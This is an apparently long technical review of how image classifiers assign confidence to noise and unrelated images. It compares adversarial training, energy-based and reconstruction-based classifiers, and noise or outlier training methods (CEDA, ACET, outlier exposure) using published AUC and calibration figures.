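High confidence on noise also occurs without adversarial training. The same comparison included JEM-0, a classifier trained to model the images as well as their labels. Its developers had written that such a network does not confidently classify nonsensical images, but Augustin and colleagues could not confirm this. JEM-0's AUC on uniform noise was 11.8%, much lower than the Mądry-lab network's.

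### Radius and training recipe

Halving the radius from 0.5 to 0.25 raised the AUC on uniform noise from 83.2% to 94.6%, almost the ordinary network's score, and improved every other row as well. The price was modest. Robust accuracy at radius 0.5 fell from 70.4% to 65.0%, while clean accuracy rose from 90.8% to 94.0%. (When an attacker may perturb the outliers, the larger radius gives the better AUC.)

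The radius cannot explain the 37-point gap in AUC on uniform noise between the two networks trained at 0.5. They also had the same clean accuracy, 90.8%, and nearly the same robust accuracy, 69.3% for the Mądry-lab network and 70.4% for the other.

Augustin and colleagues attribute their outlier detection results to heavier data augmentation, meaning random alterations of the training images. They used AutoAugment, a learned set of colour changes and distortions, together with Cutout, which blanks out a patch of each image. This explanation is plausible, but they also used a different loss to search for perturbations and stopped training early, at the point of best robust accuracy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of augmentation. Switching only the augmentation on and off would settle the matter, but they do not report that experiment for outlier detection.

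Their results for TRADES also suggest that the training recipe matters. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a variant of adversarial training that combines the ordinary loss on the clean image with a penalty for changing the prediction under perturbation. One TRADES network, trained at radius 0.5 with the official code and settings, had an average AUC of 81.8%. A second, trained at the same radius with Augustin and colleagues' own settings, reached 88.8%. The two networks given standard adversarial training at that radius averaged 81.8% and 88.9%. Switching between standard adversarial training and TRADES therefore made hardly any difference to the average, whereas switching the rest of the recipe changed it by 7 points. The paper gives no separate noise score for the TRADES networks, so it is unclear whether noise accounts for the lower average.

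These numbers come from one network per recipe, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs. Differences of a point or two could be chance. A difference of 37 points is harder to attribute to chance, but it is unclear how typical either network is of its recipe.

### Other training datasets

The Mądry-lab result on CIFAR-10 looks like an extreme case next to the results on the other three datasets. The table gives the AUC in per cent for the networks that Augustin and colleagues trained. "Photographs" is the average over the four unrelated photographic datasets used in each case.

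| Training data | Outliers | Ordinary | AT, larger radius | AT, smaller radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Uniform noise | 99.9 | 97.2 | 99.7 |
| SVHN | Smoothed noise | 97.2 | 97.5 | 99.2 |
| SVHN | Photographs | 96.2 | 87.9 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Uniform noise | 73.2 | 58.5 | 78.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 85.9 | 84.8 | 82.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs | 83.7 | 77.6 | 78.8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | Uniform noise | 98.7 | 88.2 | 87.4 |
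| Restricted ImageNet | Photographs | 91.4 | 82.7 | 85.4 |

The SVHN networks handled noise well regardless of training. At the larger radius, the drop in performance was almost entirely on photographs. On CIFAR-100, noise was hard even for the ordinary network, and adversarial training at radius 0.5 lowered the AUC to 58.5%, not far above chance. The ordinary network's score there is uncertain because its six individual scores average 82.3%, but the summary gives 84.0%. An error of ten points in one individual score would explain the difference. If the noise score is wrong, the network trained at radius 0.25 no longer beats the ordinary one.

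Two of the CIFAR-10 findings were reversed on Restricted ImageNet. The smaller radius did not help with uniform noise, and the Mądry-lab network did better on it than the networks of Augustin and colleagues, scoring 95.9%. On photographs, the Mądry-lab network was the weakest, averaging 79.4%. For this dataset, Augustin and colleagues also mixed clean and perturbed images in equal parts and used simpler augmentation, because AutoAugment had performed worse, whereas the Mądry-lab network trained only on perturbed images. No single difference in training explains the noise scores on both datasets.

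The adversarially trained network had a lower average AUC than its ordinary counterpart in nine of the ten comparisons across the four datasets. The exception, SVHN at radius 0.25, was practically a tie (97.0% against 96.9%). The MMC, by contrast, mostly improved on the three datasets of small images, falling in five of seven comparisons. It rose on SVHN at radius 0.5, from 61.5% to 67.1%, and very slightly for the Mądry-lab network on CIFAR-10.

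### Confidence on misclassified and attacked photographs

The title of a later paper, *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022), seems to contradict all this. In it, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architectures. The robust networks came from the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *RobustBench* (2020), and covered CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Grabinski and colleagues trained most of the ordinary networks themselves, without extra data. They recorded confidence on clean test images and on images perturbed by PGD or by Squares, an attack that makes random changes and uses only the network's output.

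Their measure of overconfidence is the average confidence on wrong predictions:

$$o(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \hat{z} \mid \hat{y} \neq y \,\right]$$

Here $\hat{z}$ is the confidence, $\hat{y}$ the predicted class and $y$ the true class. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained networks were consistently less overconfident than their counterparts. They were also less overconfident when Grabinski and colleagues corrupted the photographs with fog, blur and other common disturbances.

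Every input in this study has a correct class, including the images made by Squares, which Grabinski and colleagues describe as out-of-domain. For example, the correct class for a frog image altered by Squares is still frog. On static, where every prediction is wrong, the same formula would give the MMC. Grabinski and colleagues did not apply it to static or to pictures from unrelated datasets, so the study provides no direct evidence about either.

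Lower confidence on mistakes also did not always mean better ranking. For one architecture, an 18-layer residual network, confidence on clean images ranked correct predictions above wrong ones 89.6% of the time after ordinary training and 85.2% after one form of adversarial training. On images altered by PGD, the kind of attack used in the adversarial training, the figures were 9.4% and 95.9%. The decline on clean images resembles the results on outliers, where the MMC usually fell but the AUC fell too. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks overfit to the attacks seen in training, and do not conclude that these networks are better calibrated in general.

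Grabinski and colleagues report a mean expected calibration error (ECE) on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for the ordinary networks and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. ECE is normally the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but a network that is right about 95% of the time and nearly always confident cannot have an average gap of 0.67. Their definition includes an adjustable exponent, and a large exponent gives most weight to the confidence levels with the worst gaps, which might explain such high values. They also warn that ECE is hard to interpret when accuracy is below 50%. On CIFAR-100 images attacked by PGD, the ordinary networks were almost always wrong, yet their ECE was slightly lower than that of the adversarially trained networks, 0.22 against 0.23.

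By the usual definition, the differences on CIFAR-10 are much smaller. Before rescaling, Augustin and colleagues measured an ECE on held-out images of 4.8% for their ordinary network and 2.0% for the one adversarially trained at radius 0.5. After rescaling, the figures were 0.7% and 1.0%. So part of the advantage that Grabinski and colleagues observed on raw outputs may come from logit scale, which can be corrected in an ordinary network by dividing its logits by a constant.

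Augustin and colleagues also found that good calibration on test photographs did not carry over to inputs that included outliers. On CIFAR-10 test images, the unrescaled network trained at radius 0.5 had an ECE of 1.1%, so its confidence was a fair guide to its accuracy. When they replaced half of the inputs with randomly labeled outliers, which belonged to none of the ten classes, the ECE rose to 24.2%.

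### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The broadest recent evidence comes from Krumpl and colleagues, who compared 56 training recipes for a single architecture, a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet. They scored each network on eight test sets with 21 detection methods, including softmax confidence and methods based on distances between internal features or the size of gradients. Fifteen of the networks came from adversarial training code, with L2 radii from 0 to 5 and L-infinity radii from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The network with radius 0 serves as a control because its training images were not perturbed.

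| Training radius | Accuracy | Mean AUC, all methods and test sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| L2, 0.5 | 73.2% | 87.5% |
| L2, 1 | 70.5% | 86.0% |
| L2, 3 | 62.9% | 79.9% |
| L2, 5 | 56.2% | 74.5% |
| L-infinity, 1/255 | 72.1% | 85.9% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 63.9% | 80.3% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.6% | 70.6% |

L2 radii up to 0.1 made almost no difference, but beyond that the AUC fell steadily as the radius grew. At a radius of 3, it had fallen 9 points. The average AUC of Augustin and colleagues' Restricted ImageNet network fell by about the same amount at radius 3.5, from 92.9% to 83.8%, although the classes, test sets and detection methods were different. The link between larger radii and poorer separation is therefore not limited to small images or to the training recipes of 2020.

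Lower accuracy is probably part of the cause. Averaged over the 56 networks, softmax confidence ranked a correctly classified photograph above an outlier 90.7% of the time, but a misclassified photograph only 67.7% of the time. If those rates held for every network, the fall in accuracy from 75.9% to 56.2% would alone lower the AUC of softmax confidence from about 85% to 81%. The mean over all methods fell by 14 points, so the additional misclassified photographs cannot easily explain the whole drop. Methods that use richer internal features were less sensitive to misclassification. GRAM, for example, which compares correlations between features at several depths, scored 89.7% on both kinds of photograph.

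The study also complicates the claim that robust networks are better calibrated. Krumpl and colleagues measured an ECE of 3.6% for the standard ImageNet network and 8.9% for the one trained at an L-infinity radius of 4/255. Grabinski and colleagues had found a lower ECE for the robust network on ImageNet. Both papers may well have tested the same robust network, since they report the same accuracy for it, 63.9%. They calculated ECE differently, which could explain the disagreement.

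This comparison includes noise only as part of a mixture. The synthetic test images, which come from *In or Out?* (2023), include blurred, pixel-shuffled ImageNet images, and blobs made by blurring random coloured dots and setting the darker values to zero. Krumpl and colleagues found that scores on the synthetic and "extreme" categories often varied more between networks than scores on photographs of unfamiliar objects. They conclude that training can have a stronger and less predictable effect on structurally simple inputs, which fits the erratic noise scores of 2020. However, the figures for individual networks are averages over all the test sets and detection methods, so they do not show how confident any adversarially trained network was on noise alone.

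Two papers study related questions but do not answer this one. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) examines how adversarial training affects outlier detection. But the robust CIFAR-10 networks it names, such as one trained with AugMix, come mainly from the leaderboard for general corruptions such as blur and fog. Resistance to those corruptions is different from resistance to worst-case perturbations. *HALO* (2025) considers standard adversarial training and TRADES, and argues that neither is enough for robust outlier detection. However, its argument concerns outliers that an attacker has perturbed, and its motivating experiment uses points in a plane instead of images.

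None of these three recent papers reports softmax confidence on uniform noise for a current adversarially trained network, and the 2020 measurements still appear to be the most direct evidence. Robust networks have changed considerably since then. Among the CIFAR-10 networks that Grabinski and colleagues collected in 2022, one had 65.9% robust accuracy on the L-infinity leaderboard, compared with 49.3% for a network from Mądry's laboratory. Larger architectures and additional training images account for much of that progress. The training recipe mattered a great deal in 2020, so the score of 46.1% on static applies only to one early network, and current ones could do better or worse.

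## Searching for confident inputs from noise or unrelated images

Random sampling shows how a classifier treats typical noise, but it can miss rarer inputs that get much higher confidence. Researchers find these by search. They start from a noise image or an unrelated photograph, pick a target class $k$, and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability of that class:

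$$z^{t+1} = \Pi\left( z^{t} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_z \log p_k(z^{t}) \right)$$

The search again uses projected gradient descent, but to raise the probability of a label the attacker chose. Some versions follow the gradient itself instead of its sign.

The projection Π determines what the search can show. If Π only keeps pixel values within the allowed range, the search can move any distance from the starting image, and it tests whether confident but meaningless images exist. Someone has to inspect the results, because the allowed range also includes every real photograph of a frog, and a search for "frog" that ends at a picture of a frog has not exposed a fault.

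Alternatively, Π can keep the image within a small radius of its starting point. An L2 radius of 1.0 around a CIFAR-10 noise image lets the attacker move all 3,072 values by about 0.018 each, which is less than 5 on the 0–255 scale. The result still looks like static, so high confidence is an error. The share of starting points that lead to such an error shows how close ordinary noise lies to confidently labelled noise. If either version of the search finds nothing, the search may have been too weak.

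An attacker may have practical reasons to stay near the starting image. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) attacked a commercial content moderation service that sorts pictures into "safe" and four objectionable classes. They started with 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and Gaussian noise, all of which the service had labelled safe. After about 3,000 queries, they could make the service assign each image to any of the four objectionable classes, with an average confidence of 70%. Someone who uploaded many such images could overwhelm the human moderators with false alarms, but only if the images remained harmless.

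### From one gradient step to a hundred

Ordinary networks usually make confident predictions on random noise, without a search for special inputs. Besides the MNIST network that failed on 98.35% of Gaussian noise inputs, Goodfellow and colleagues tested a convolutional network for CIFAR-10. It assigned some class a probability above 50% on 93.4% of such inputs, with an average confidence of 84.4% on these errors. They also replaced the softmax of the MNIST network with ten independent outputs, which can all be close to zero at once. The error rate fell only to 68%, so the softmax's lack of a "none of these" option explains only part of the problem.

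Frogs were common among the false positives on CIFAR-10, but no noise input was classified as an airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck. Getting a particular class is therefore harder than getting any class. To get a particular class, Goodfellow and colleagues drew a noise input, took one step along the gradient of that class's probability, and started again with new noise if the probability was still below 50%.

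A single small step succeeded 75.3% of the time on average across the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Airplanes were the hardest class, at 24.7%, or about four attempts per fooling image. The step always worked for trucks, even though the classifier had never labeled unmodified noise as a truck.

Nguyen and colleagues used thousands of generations of evolution to make their fooling images. Goodfellow and colleagues consider this more than was necessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and attribute the elaborate patterns in those images to the search procedure. But their confidence threshold of 50% was much easier to reach than the 99% that Nguyen and colleagues often obtained. Many of their inputs were also not valid images, because MNIST pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and about half of the values in this Gaussian noise are negative.

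Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, ran a longer search on adversarially trained networks. They started from faint Gaussian noise and took 100 gradient steps towards each of the ten classes, with no limit on the distance except that the images had to stay in the valid range. For both MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tested one unprotected network and two adversarially trained ones that Mądry's group had released. Every network reached 100% confidence in every class.

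For Galloway and colleagues, a robust network could either give the input low confidence or lead the search to turn the noise into something that resembles the target class. The adversarially trained networks partly did the second. In one MNIST network, the images for 3, 4 and 7 were almost identifiable, and the CIFAR-10 images for "ship" gained blue pixels near the corners, where a photograph would show water. Blue corners are a reason to prefer "ship" to "frog", but they hardly justify 100% confidence. The experiment produced only one image per class and network, so it shows that such images exist but not how common they are.

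### A classifier that compares images with its own reconstructions

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) ran a similar search on MNIST in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*. They started from random noise and looked for images that a classifier would label "1" with at least 90% confidence. They found unrecognisable images that met this threshold for an ordinary convolutional network and for the Mądry-lab network, but not for their own classifier, ABS (analysis by synthesis).

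ABS has a separate image generator for each digit, which turns a short list of numbers $u$ into a picture $G_c(u)$ of digit $c$. To classify an image $x$, it looks for the list that best reproduces $x$ with each generator. It tries 8,000 random lists, then improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. The score of class $c$ is, up to a constant,

$$\ell_c(x) = \max_u \left[ -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2} \| G_c(u) - x \|^2 - D(u) \right]$$

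where σ sets how strongly a mismatch counts and $D(u)$ is a penalty for unusual lists. The score falls with the squared distance between the image and the best available reconstruction. Static is far from anything the ten generators can draw, so all ten scores are very low.

Low scores alone would not produce low confidence, because the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Schott and colleagues therefore added a positive constant η to every term:

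$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_y(x)} + \eta}{\sum_{c} \left( e^{\alpha \ell_c(x)} + \eta \right)}$$

Suppose that for a clear digit the exponential is 1 for the right class and almost 0 for the other nine. With η = 0.0125 added to each exponential, the confidence is 1.0125/1.125, or 90%. For static, suppose one class has an exponential of $10^{-6}$ and the others $10^{-9}$. Without η, the first class would get 99%, even though it fits the image very poorly. With η, all ten numerators are almost exactly 0.0125, so each class gets about 10%.

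The constant works only if the scores decrease with distance from the data. Schott and colleagues also tried it in ordinary convolutional networks and saw no improvement on unrecognisable images, probably because the logits of such networks can be large far from the data, which makes the constant negligible. The scores in ABS do decrease with distance, as do the outputs of the radial basis function networks that Goodfellow and colleagues tested.

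The comparison probably favors ABS somewhat. Schott and colleagues chose η so that the median confidence on clean test digits was 90%, so about half of the real digits would also have missed the threshold set for the noise. They also acknowledge that the structure of ABS prevents gradients from being computed, which may give it an unfair advantage against attacks. Still, the formula gives a reason, independent of any search, to expect low confidence on static. Scaling is a bigger problem. ABS matched the ordinary network's accuracy of about 99% on MNIST but reached only 54% in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10.

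### Small perturbations around noise

Sehwag and colleagues compared attacks on noise with attacks on real images. For each image, they chose a random target class other than the current prediction and used projected gradient descent to perturb the image toward that class within an L-infinity radius. An attack succeeded if the classifier then predicted the target class.

The experiments covered two kinds of robust network, one trained adversarially and the other provably. Adversarial training minimises the loss at the perturbations an attack finds, whereas provable training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss near each training image. In the table, the percentages in brackets are the average confidence of the successful attacks.

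| Network | Attack radius | Success on real images | Success on Gaussian noise | Confidence on unmodified noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 8/255 | 22.9% (81%) | 87.9% (86%) | 52% |
| CIFAR-10, provable training | 8/255 | 15.1% (41%) | 29.1% (32%) | 31% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 0.3 | 1.5% (76%) | 100% (100%) | 92% |
| MNIST, provable training | 0.1 | 0.6% (64%) | 79.0% (99%) | 91% |

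On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, attacks succeeded almost four times as often on noise as on photographs. Some difference is expected, because training taught the network to predict a photograph's true class, such as "cat", throughout a small ball around the photograph, and noise has no true class. An ideal network would give every class about 10% on noise, so the slightest perturbation could change which class came first. Sehwag and colleagues' measure would count that harmless change as a successful attack.

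The confidence is therefore more informative than the success rate. On this network it rose from 52% on unmodified noise to 86% after a successful attack, close to the 93% for correctly classified photographs. The 86% figure excludes failed attacks, but even if the target class had ended at zero probability in all of them, its average probability over all noise images would be 76%, still above the original 52%.

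The provably trained CIFAR-10 network looks quite different by this standard. Attacks succeeded in changing the label about twice as often on noise as on photographs, but average confidence was 32%, practically the same as on unmodified noise. This is only weak evidence in favour of provable training, because the network was also unsure about photographs. It classified only 66.2% of clean photographs correctly, with an average confidence of 57% on those. Its training also covered a radius of only 2/255, a quarter of the attack radius.

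The provably trained MNIST network is a better test because training and attack used the same radius. Attacks on digits almost never succeeded, while 79.0% of attacks on noise did, with 99% confidence. The guarantee covers only inputs near digits, so these results do not contradict it. The network was already 91% confident on unmodified noise, so the attack mainly let the attacker choose which class it predicted confidently.

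When Sehwag and colleagues targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability, their success rate on noise fell to 7.1% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, with an average confidence of 39%. It fell to zero for both provably trained networks but remained at 100% for the adversarially trained MNIST network, where the radius of 0.3 allowed much larger changes.

Noise was also an extreme case among the unrelated inputs. On the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, random-target attacks succeeded on 45% to 55% of photographs from three other collections, with a confidence of 78% to 80%. They succeeded on only 5.1% of handwritten digits. Sehwag and colleagues tentatively attribute the low rate to the digits' particular structure.

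### Worst-case AUC

Worst-case AUC avoids the problem of harmless label changes, because it counts an attack only if it raises the classifier's confidence on the outlier above its confidence on a real photograph. Augustin and colleagues estimated it for the same networks they had tested on unmodified outliers. They searched within an L2 radius of 1.0 around each of up to 1,024 images per outlier set, using 100 steps and five random restarts per image. The table gives the resulting upper bounds for CIFAR-10 in per cent, including those for the energy-based classifier JEM-0.

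| Outliers | Ordinary | Mądry lab, radius 0.5 | AT, radius 0.5 | AT, radius 0.25 | JEM-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 9.4 | 20.7 | 62.0 | 67.8 | 2.5 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.0 | 62.9 | 67.9 | 38.8 | 16.5 |
| SVHN | 0.0 | 57.1 | 62.0 | 40.1 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0 | 47.9 | 48.5 | 31.8 | 19.2 |
| LSUN classrooms | 0.0 | 52.0 | 52.8 | 36.5 | 20.6 |
| ImageNet subset | 0.0 | 50.6 | 51.1 | 36.8 | 21.2 |
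| Average | 1.6 | 48.5 | 57.4 | 42.0 | 14.6 |

Under attack, the ordinary network's average AUC fell from 94.2% to 1.6%, and the network was more confident on nearly every outlier than on nearly every real photograph. The AUC of the network adversarially trained at radius 0.5 fell much less, from 88.9% to 57.4%. Adversarial training discourages rapid changes in the output near photographs, and some of this stability evidently extends to unrelated images.

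The benefit does not extend far enough to make confidence useful under attack, since 57.4% is little better than guessing and a stronger search could lower it further. Adversarial training also helped only partly on the other datasets. Training at radius 0.5 raised the average from 8.5% to 51.1% on SVHN and from 0.4% to 29.9% on CIFAR-100. On Restricted ImageNet, where the attack radius was 7, training at radius 3.5 raised it from zero to about 39%. The attack radius was always at least twice the training radius, and a smaller one would have lowered the averages less.

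Uniform noise again gave erratic results. It was the only outlier set on which the smaller training radius did better, and the Mądry-lab network's AUC was only 20.7%. That AUC had been 46.1% before any attack, which means much of the network's failure on uniform noise did not depend on a search.

### Searches that produce real class features

High confidence at the end of a search may be justified. If the search has changed the noise into a convincing image of a frog, "frog" is the right answer and shouldn't be counted as an error. Searches on adversarially trained networks produce such convincing images much more often than searches on ordinary ones.

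Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate images. They raised the score of a chosen class in an adversarially trained network and obtained varied and fairly realistic images of that class. On ImageNet, their images beat those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which is higher when a separate classifier labels the images confidently. They warn that this score may favour their method, because adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. BigGAN did far better on a measure that compares generated images with real ones statistically.

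One explanation is that an adversarially trained network has to ignore faint patterns that would sway an ordinary one, so only visible changes can shift its answer. *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2021) links the effect to a flat region that adversarial training creates around real data. It also reports that an ordinary classifier can generate images if it is trained on images with added random noise. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) applies the effect by using a robust classifier to steer a separate image generator.

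However, Santurkar and colleagues drew each starting image from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the target class's training images, rather than from plain noise, so it already had roughly the colours and layout of that class. They also let the search travel an L2 distance of 30 on CIFAR-10, which is 60 times the training radius and almost twice the distance from uniform noise to a mid-grey image. Their results show what raises an adversarially trained network's confidence in a class when the search can change almost everything in the image, but not that every image classified with high confidence contains the predicted class.

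The norm used in training may matter too. Santurkar and colleagues trained with L2 perturbations, whereas Galloway and Schott tested networks trained with L-infinity perturbations. When Santurkar and colleagues used an L-infinity network that distinguished horses from zebras to turn zebras into horses, the results were unconvincing. The network seemed to associate horses with blue sky, much as the "ship" images of Galloway and colleagues had gained blue corners. A feature that separates two classes in the training set can be far from enough to identify either class.

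### The claim for energy-based classifiers

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, made a stronger claim for JEM, a classifier that also learns which images are likely. JEM interprets the logits as a joint model of images and labels, which gives each image the density

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{y} e^{f_y(x)}$$

where $Z$ is an unknown constant that makes the total probability one. Raising all logits by the same amount leaves the class probabilities unchanged but makes the image more likely under the model. Training combines the usual cross-entropy with a second term, which raises the density of real images and lowers that of images generated by the network itself. To generate them, JEM starts from uniform noise and climbs the density gradient, adding a little noise at each step.

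Grathwohl and colleagues tested JEM by starting from noise and searching for images that it classified as "car" with more than 90% confidence. The same search produced unstructured noise for an ordinary network and "somewhat structured, but unrealistic" images for an adversarially trained one. For JEM, it produced images with visible features of cars, and the researchers concluded that JEM "does not confidently classify nonsensical images".

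This seems hard to reconcile with the AUC of 11.8% that Augustin and colleagues measured on uniform noise for JEM-0, the version that classifies an image as it is, without first moving it to a more likely one nearby. In almost nine of ten comparisons, JEM-0 was more confident on the noise than on a real photograph, even though no search had added features to the noise.

The two results are compatible. A search for "car" has to continue until the classifier confidently labels the image a car, even if it already assigns the starting noise to another class with high confidence. The final image doesn't show how confident the classifier was on the starting noise. JEM's training probably does not prevent such confidence either, because its second term controls the density and not the class probabilities. If the logits for a noise image are −20 for frog and −30 for the other nine classes, the density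 is extremely low, but the confidence is 99.96%.

Augustin and colleagues also examined when class features appear. They started from unrelated photographs, changed them to raise each network's confidence in the class it already predicted, and recorded the images at L2 radii from 0.5 to 3. On CIFAR-10, good class features eventually appeared with the adversarially trained network, but it was highly confident before strong ones were visible. On SVHN, the adversarially trained networks often reached high confidence without any clear digit. Networks also trained to have low confidence around outliers became confident much more gradually, but they too sometimes reached high confidence without recognisable features.

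These judgements were made by eye, and it is hard to tell whether an attacked photograph shows features of the predicted class. When Augustin and colleagues perturbed real test images, they saw class features at a radius of only 1.0, the same radius as in their worst-case AUC. The classifier's confidence on some attacked photographs may therefore be partly justified. This is much less plausible for uniform noise, because its pixel values typically differ from mid-grey by about 0.29, some 16 times the average change that the attack allows. Any class features the attack added would be practically invisible.

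## Training for low confidence on noise and outliers

Adversarial training uses no images from outside the network's classes. The most direct remedy is to add such images and train the network to assign every class the same probability on them. Hein and colleagues tried this with artificial noise in a method called CEDA (confidence enhancing data augmentation).

### CEDA

CEDA trains the network to minimise

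$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \; + \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[ \max_{k} \log p_k(Z) \right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy on the $N$ labelled images. In the second, $Z$ is a noise image, and the largest log probability is the logarithm of the network's confidence. With ten classes, this term is 0 at full confidence and falls to its minimum of −2.3 when every class has a probability of 10%. Hein and colleagues set λ to 1, so half of each training batch consisted of labelled images and half of noise.

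They used their smoothed noise, an equal mix of shuffled training images and uniform noise, blurred and then stretched back to full contrast. The blurring filter had a standard deviation between 1.0 and 2.5 pixels. The stretch matters because blurring averages neighbouring pixels and removes most of the contrast. At a standard deviation of 2 pixels, the typical deviation of uniform noise from mid-grey falls from about 0.29 to about 0.04.

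### ACET

CEDA lowers confidence only at the noise images it happens to draw. Hein and colleagues expected that it might need too many samples to cover all the noise, and earlier work had shown that extra training images alone do not stop adversarial attacks. Their second method, ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), therefore applies the same loss at the worst point near each noise image:

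$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log p_{y_i}(x_i) \; + \; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{Z}\left[ \max_{\|u-Z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \max_{k} \log p_k(u) \right]$$

With the original settings, one training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled images and make an equal number of smoothed noise images.
2. From each noise image, run 40 steps of PGD to raise the confidence, with a step size of 0.0075 and an L-infinity radius of 0.3. Keep the point with the highest confidence.
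3. Add the average log confidence at these points to the average cross-entropy on the labelled images.
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the sum.

CEDA omits the search in step 2. Forty moves of 0.0075 add up to 0.3, just enough to move a pixel value from its starting point to the edge of the permitted range. A change of 0.3 per pixel would badly damage a photograph, but here the result only has to look like noise. Hein and colleagues saw no resemblance to CIFAR-10 images in the perturbed noise.

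### Results of training on noise

Hein and colleagues trained one network with each method on four datasets. All the networks, including the ordinary ones, used weight decay, a penalty on large weights that reduces overconfidence by itself. For the test on perturbed noise, the attack took 200 steps instead of 40. These are the results for CIFAR-10, in per cent:

| Test images | MMC, ordinary | MMC, CEDA | MMC, ACET | AUC, ordinary | AUC, CEDA | AUC, ACET |
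|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 82.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Perturbed noise | 100.0 | 98.5 | 11.2 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 99.9 |
| SVHN | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 | 85.0 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 | 85.6 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.8 | 73.5 | 74.5 | 87.2 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet subset | 75.7 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 85.9 |

CEDA and ACET both lowered confidence on smoothed noise to the minimum of 10%. This was the easiest test, because the test noise was generated the same way as the training noise. When an attacker could perturb the noise, CEDA's confidence rose to 98.5%, while ACET's was 11.2%.

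Training on noise lowered confidence on both noise and SVHN. The large drop on SVHN is more impressive, since neither method had used house numbers in training. But confidence hardly changed on the other three collections, whose images resemble the training set.

Hein and colleagues attribute the difference to image structure. Classrooms and house numbers are equally unrelated to frogs and trucks, so the relevant resemblance is probably in texture and detail rather than subject. Pictures of house numbers are often just a few blurry patches of colour, so they look more like smoothed noise than pictures of classrooms do.

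The SVHN classifier fits this explanation. It was trained only on house numbers and noise, so every photographic test set was fairly unlike its training images, and its confidence fell on all of them. On classrooms, confidence dropped from 72.2% with ordinary training to 36.4% with CEDA and 14.8% with ACET. The MNIST classifier's confidence stayed high on handwritten letters, which share their strokes with digits, falling only from 82.1% with ordinary training to 78.7% with CEDA and 75.2% with ACET.

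Test error changed little with CEDA or ACET. On CIFAR-10 it was 8.87% for both ordinary training and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET. The largest relative increase was on MNIST, where the CEDA network misclassified 74 of 10,000 digits, compared with 51 for the ordinary network.

The study had no adversarially trained baseline. It compared only ordinary training, CEDA and ACET, so it does not show how an adversarially trained network would have responded to the same noise. (ACET also lowered confidence on perturbed test images, although it had never trained on any.)

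### Outlier exposure

At about the same time, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, replaced the noise with a broad collection of real images. For CIFAR-10 they used 80 Million Tiny Images, a set of small pictures scraped from the web, after removing the images that also appear in the CIFAR datasets. Outlier exposure minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[ -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x') \right]$$

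where $x'$ is an outlier. The second term is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the uniform distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and applied this objective for ten epochs (passes through the training set) to a network that had already learned to classify.

The CEDA loss and the outlier exposure loss have the same minimum but behave differently when the network is very confident. Suppose a ten-class network gives an outlier a 99.9% probability of being a frog. A small change in the frog logit changes the CEDA loss by only 0.001 times as much, because the confidence has levelled off near 100%. It changes the outlier exposure loss by about 0.9 times as much, so that loss corrects the mistake much faster. This may be why Augustin and colleagues found the CEDA loss harder to optimise. In practice, the difference between the two is usually minor, according to *Certifiably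 Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*.

Outlier exposure raised the average AUC of the CIFAR-10 network across eight test sets from 89.3% to 97.8%. On CIFAR-100, where training on noise had not helped, it raised the average from 87.9% to 93.3%. The AUC on Gaussian noise rose from 94.7% to 99.6%, although the network had trained on photographs, not noise. The classification error rate increased slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. When Hendrycks and colleagues used outliers from the start of training, the error rate fell to 4.26%.

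This improvement depends more on the choice of outliers than on the choice of loss. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* tests both losses with the same Tiny Images outliers. The AUC on CIFAR-100 rose from 84.3% for ordinary training to 91.8% with the CEDA loss and 92.4% with outlier exposure.

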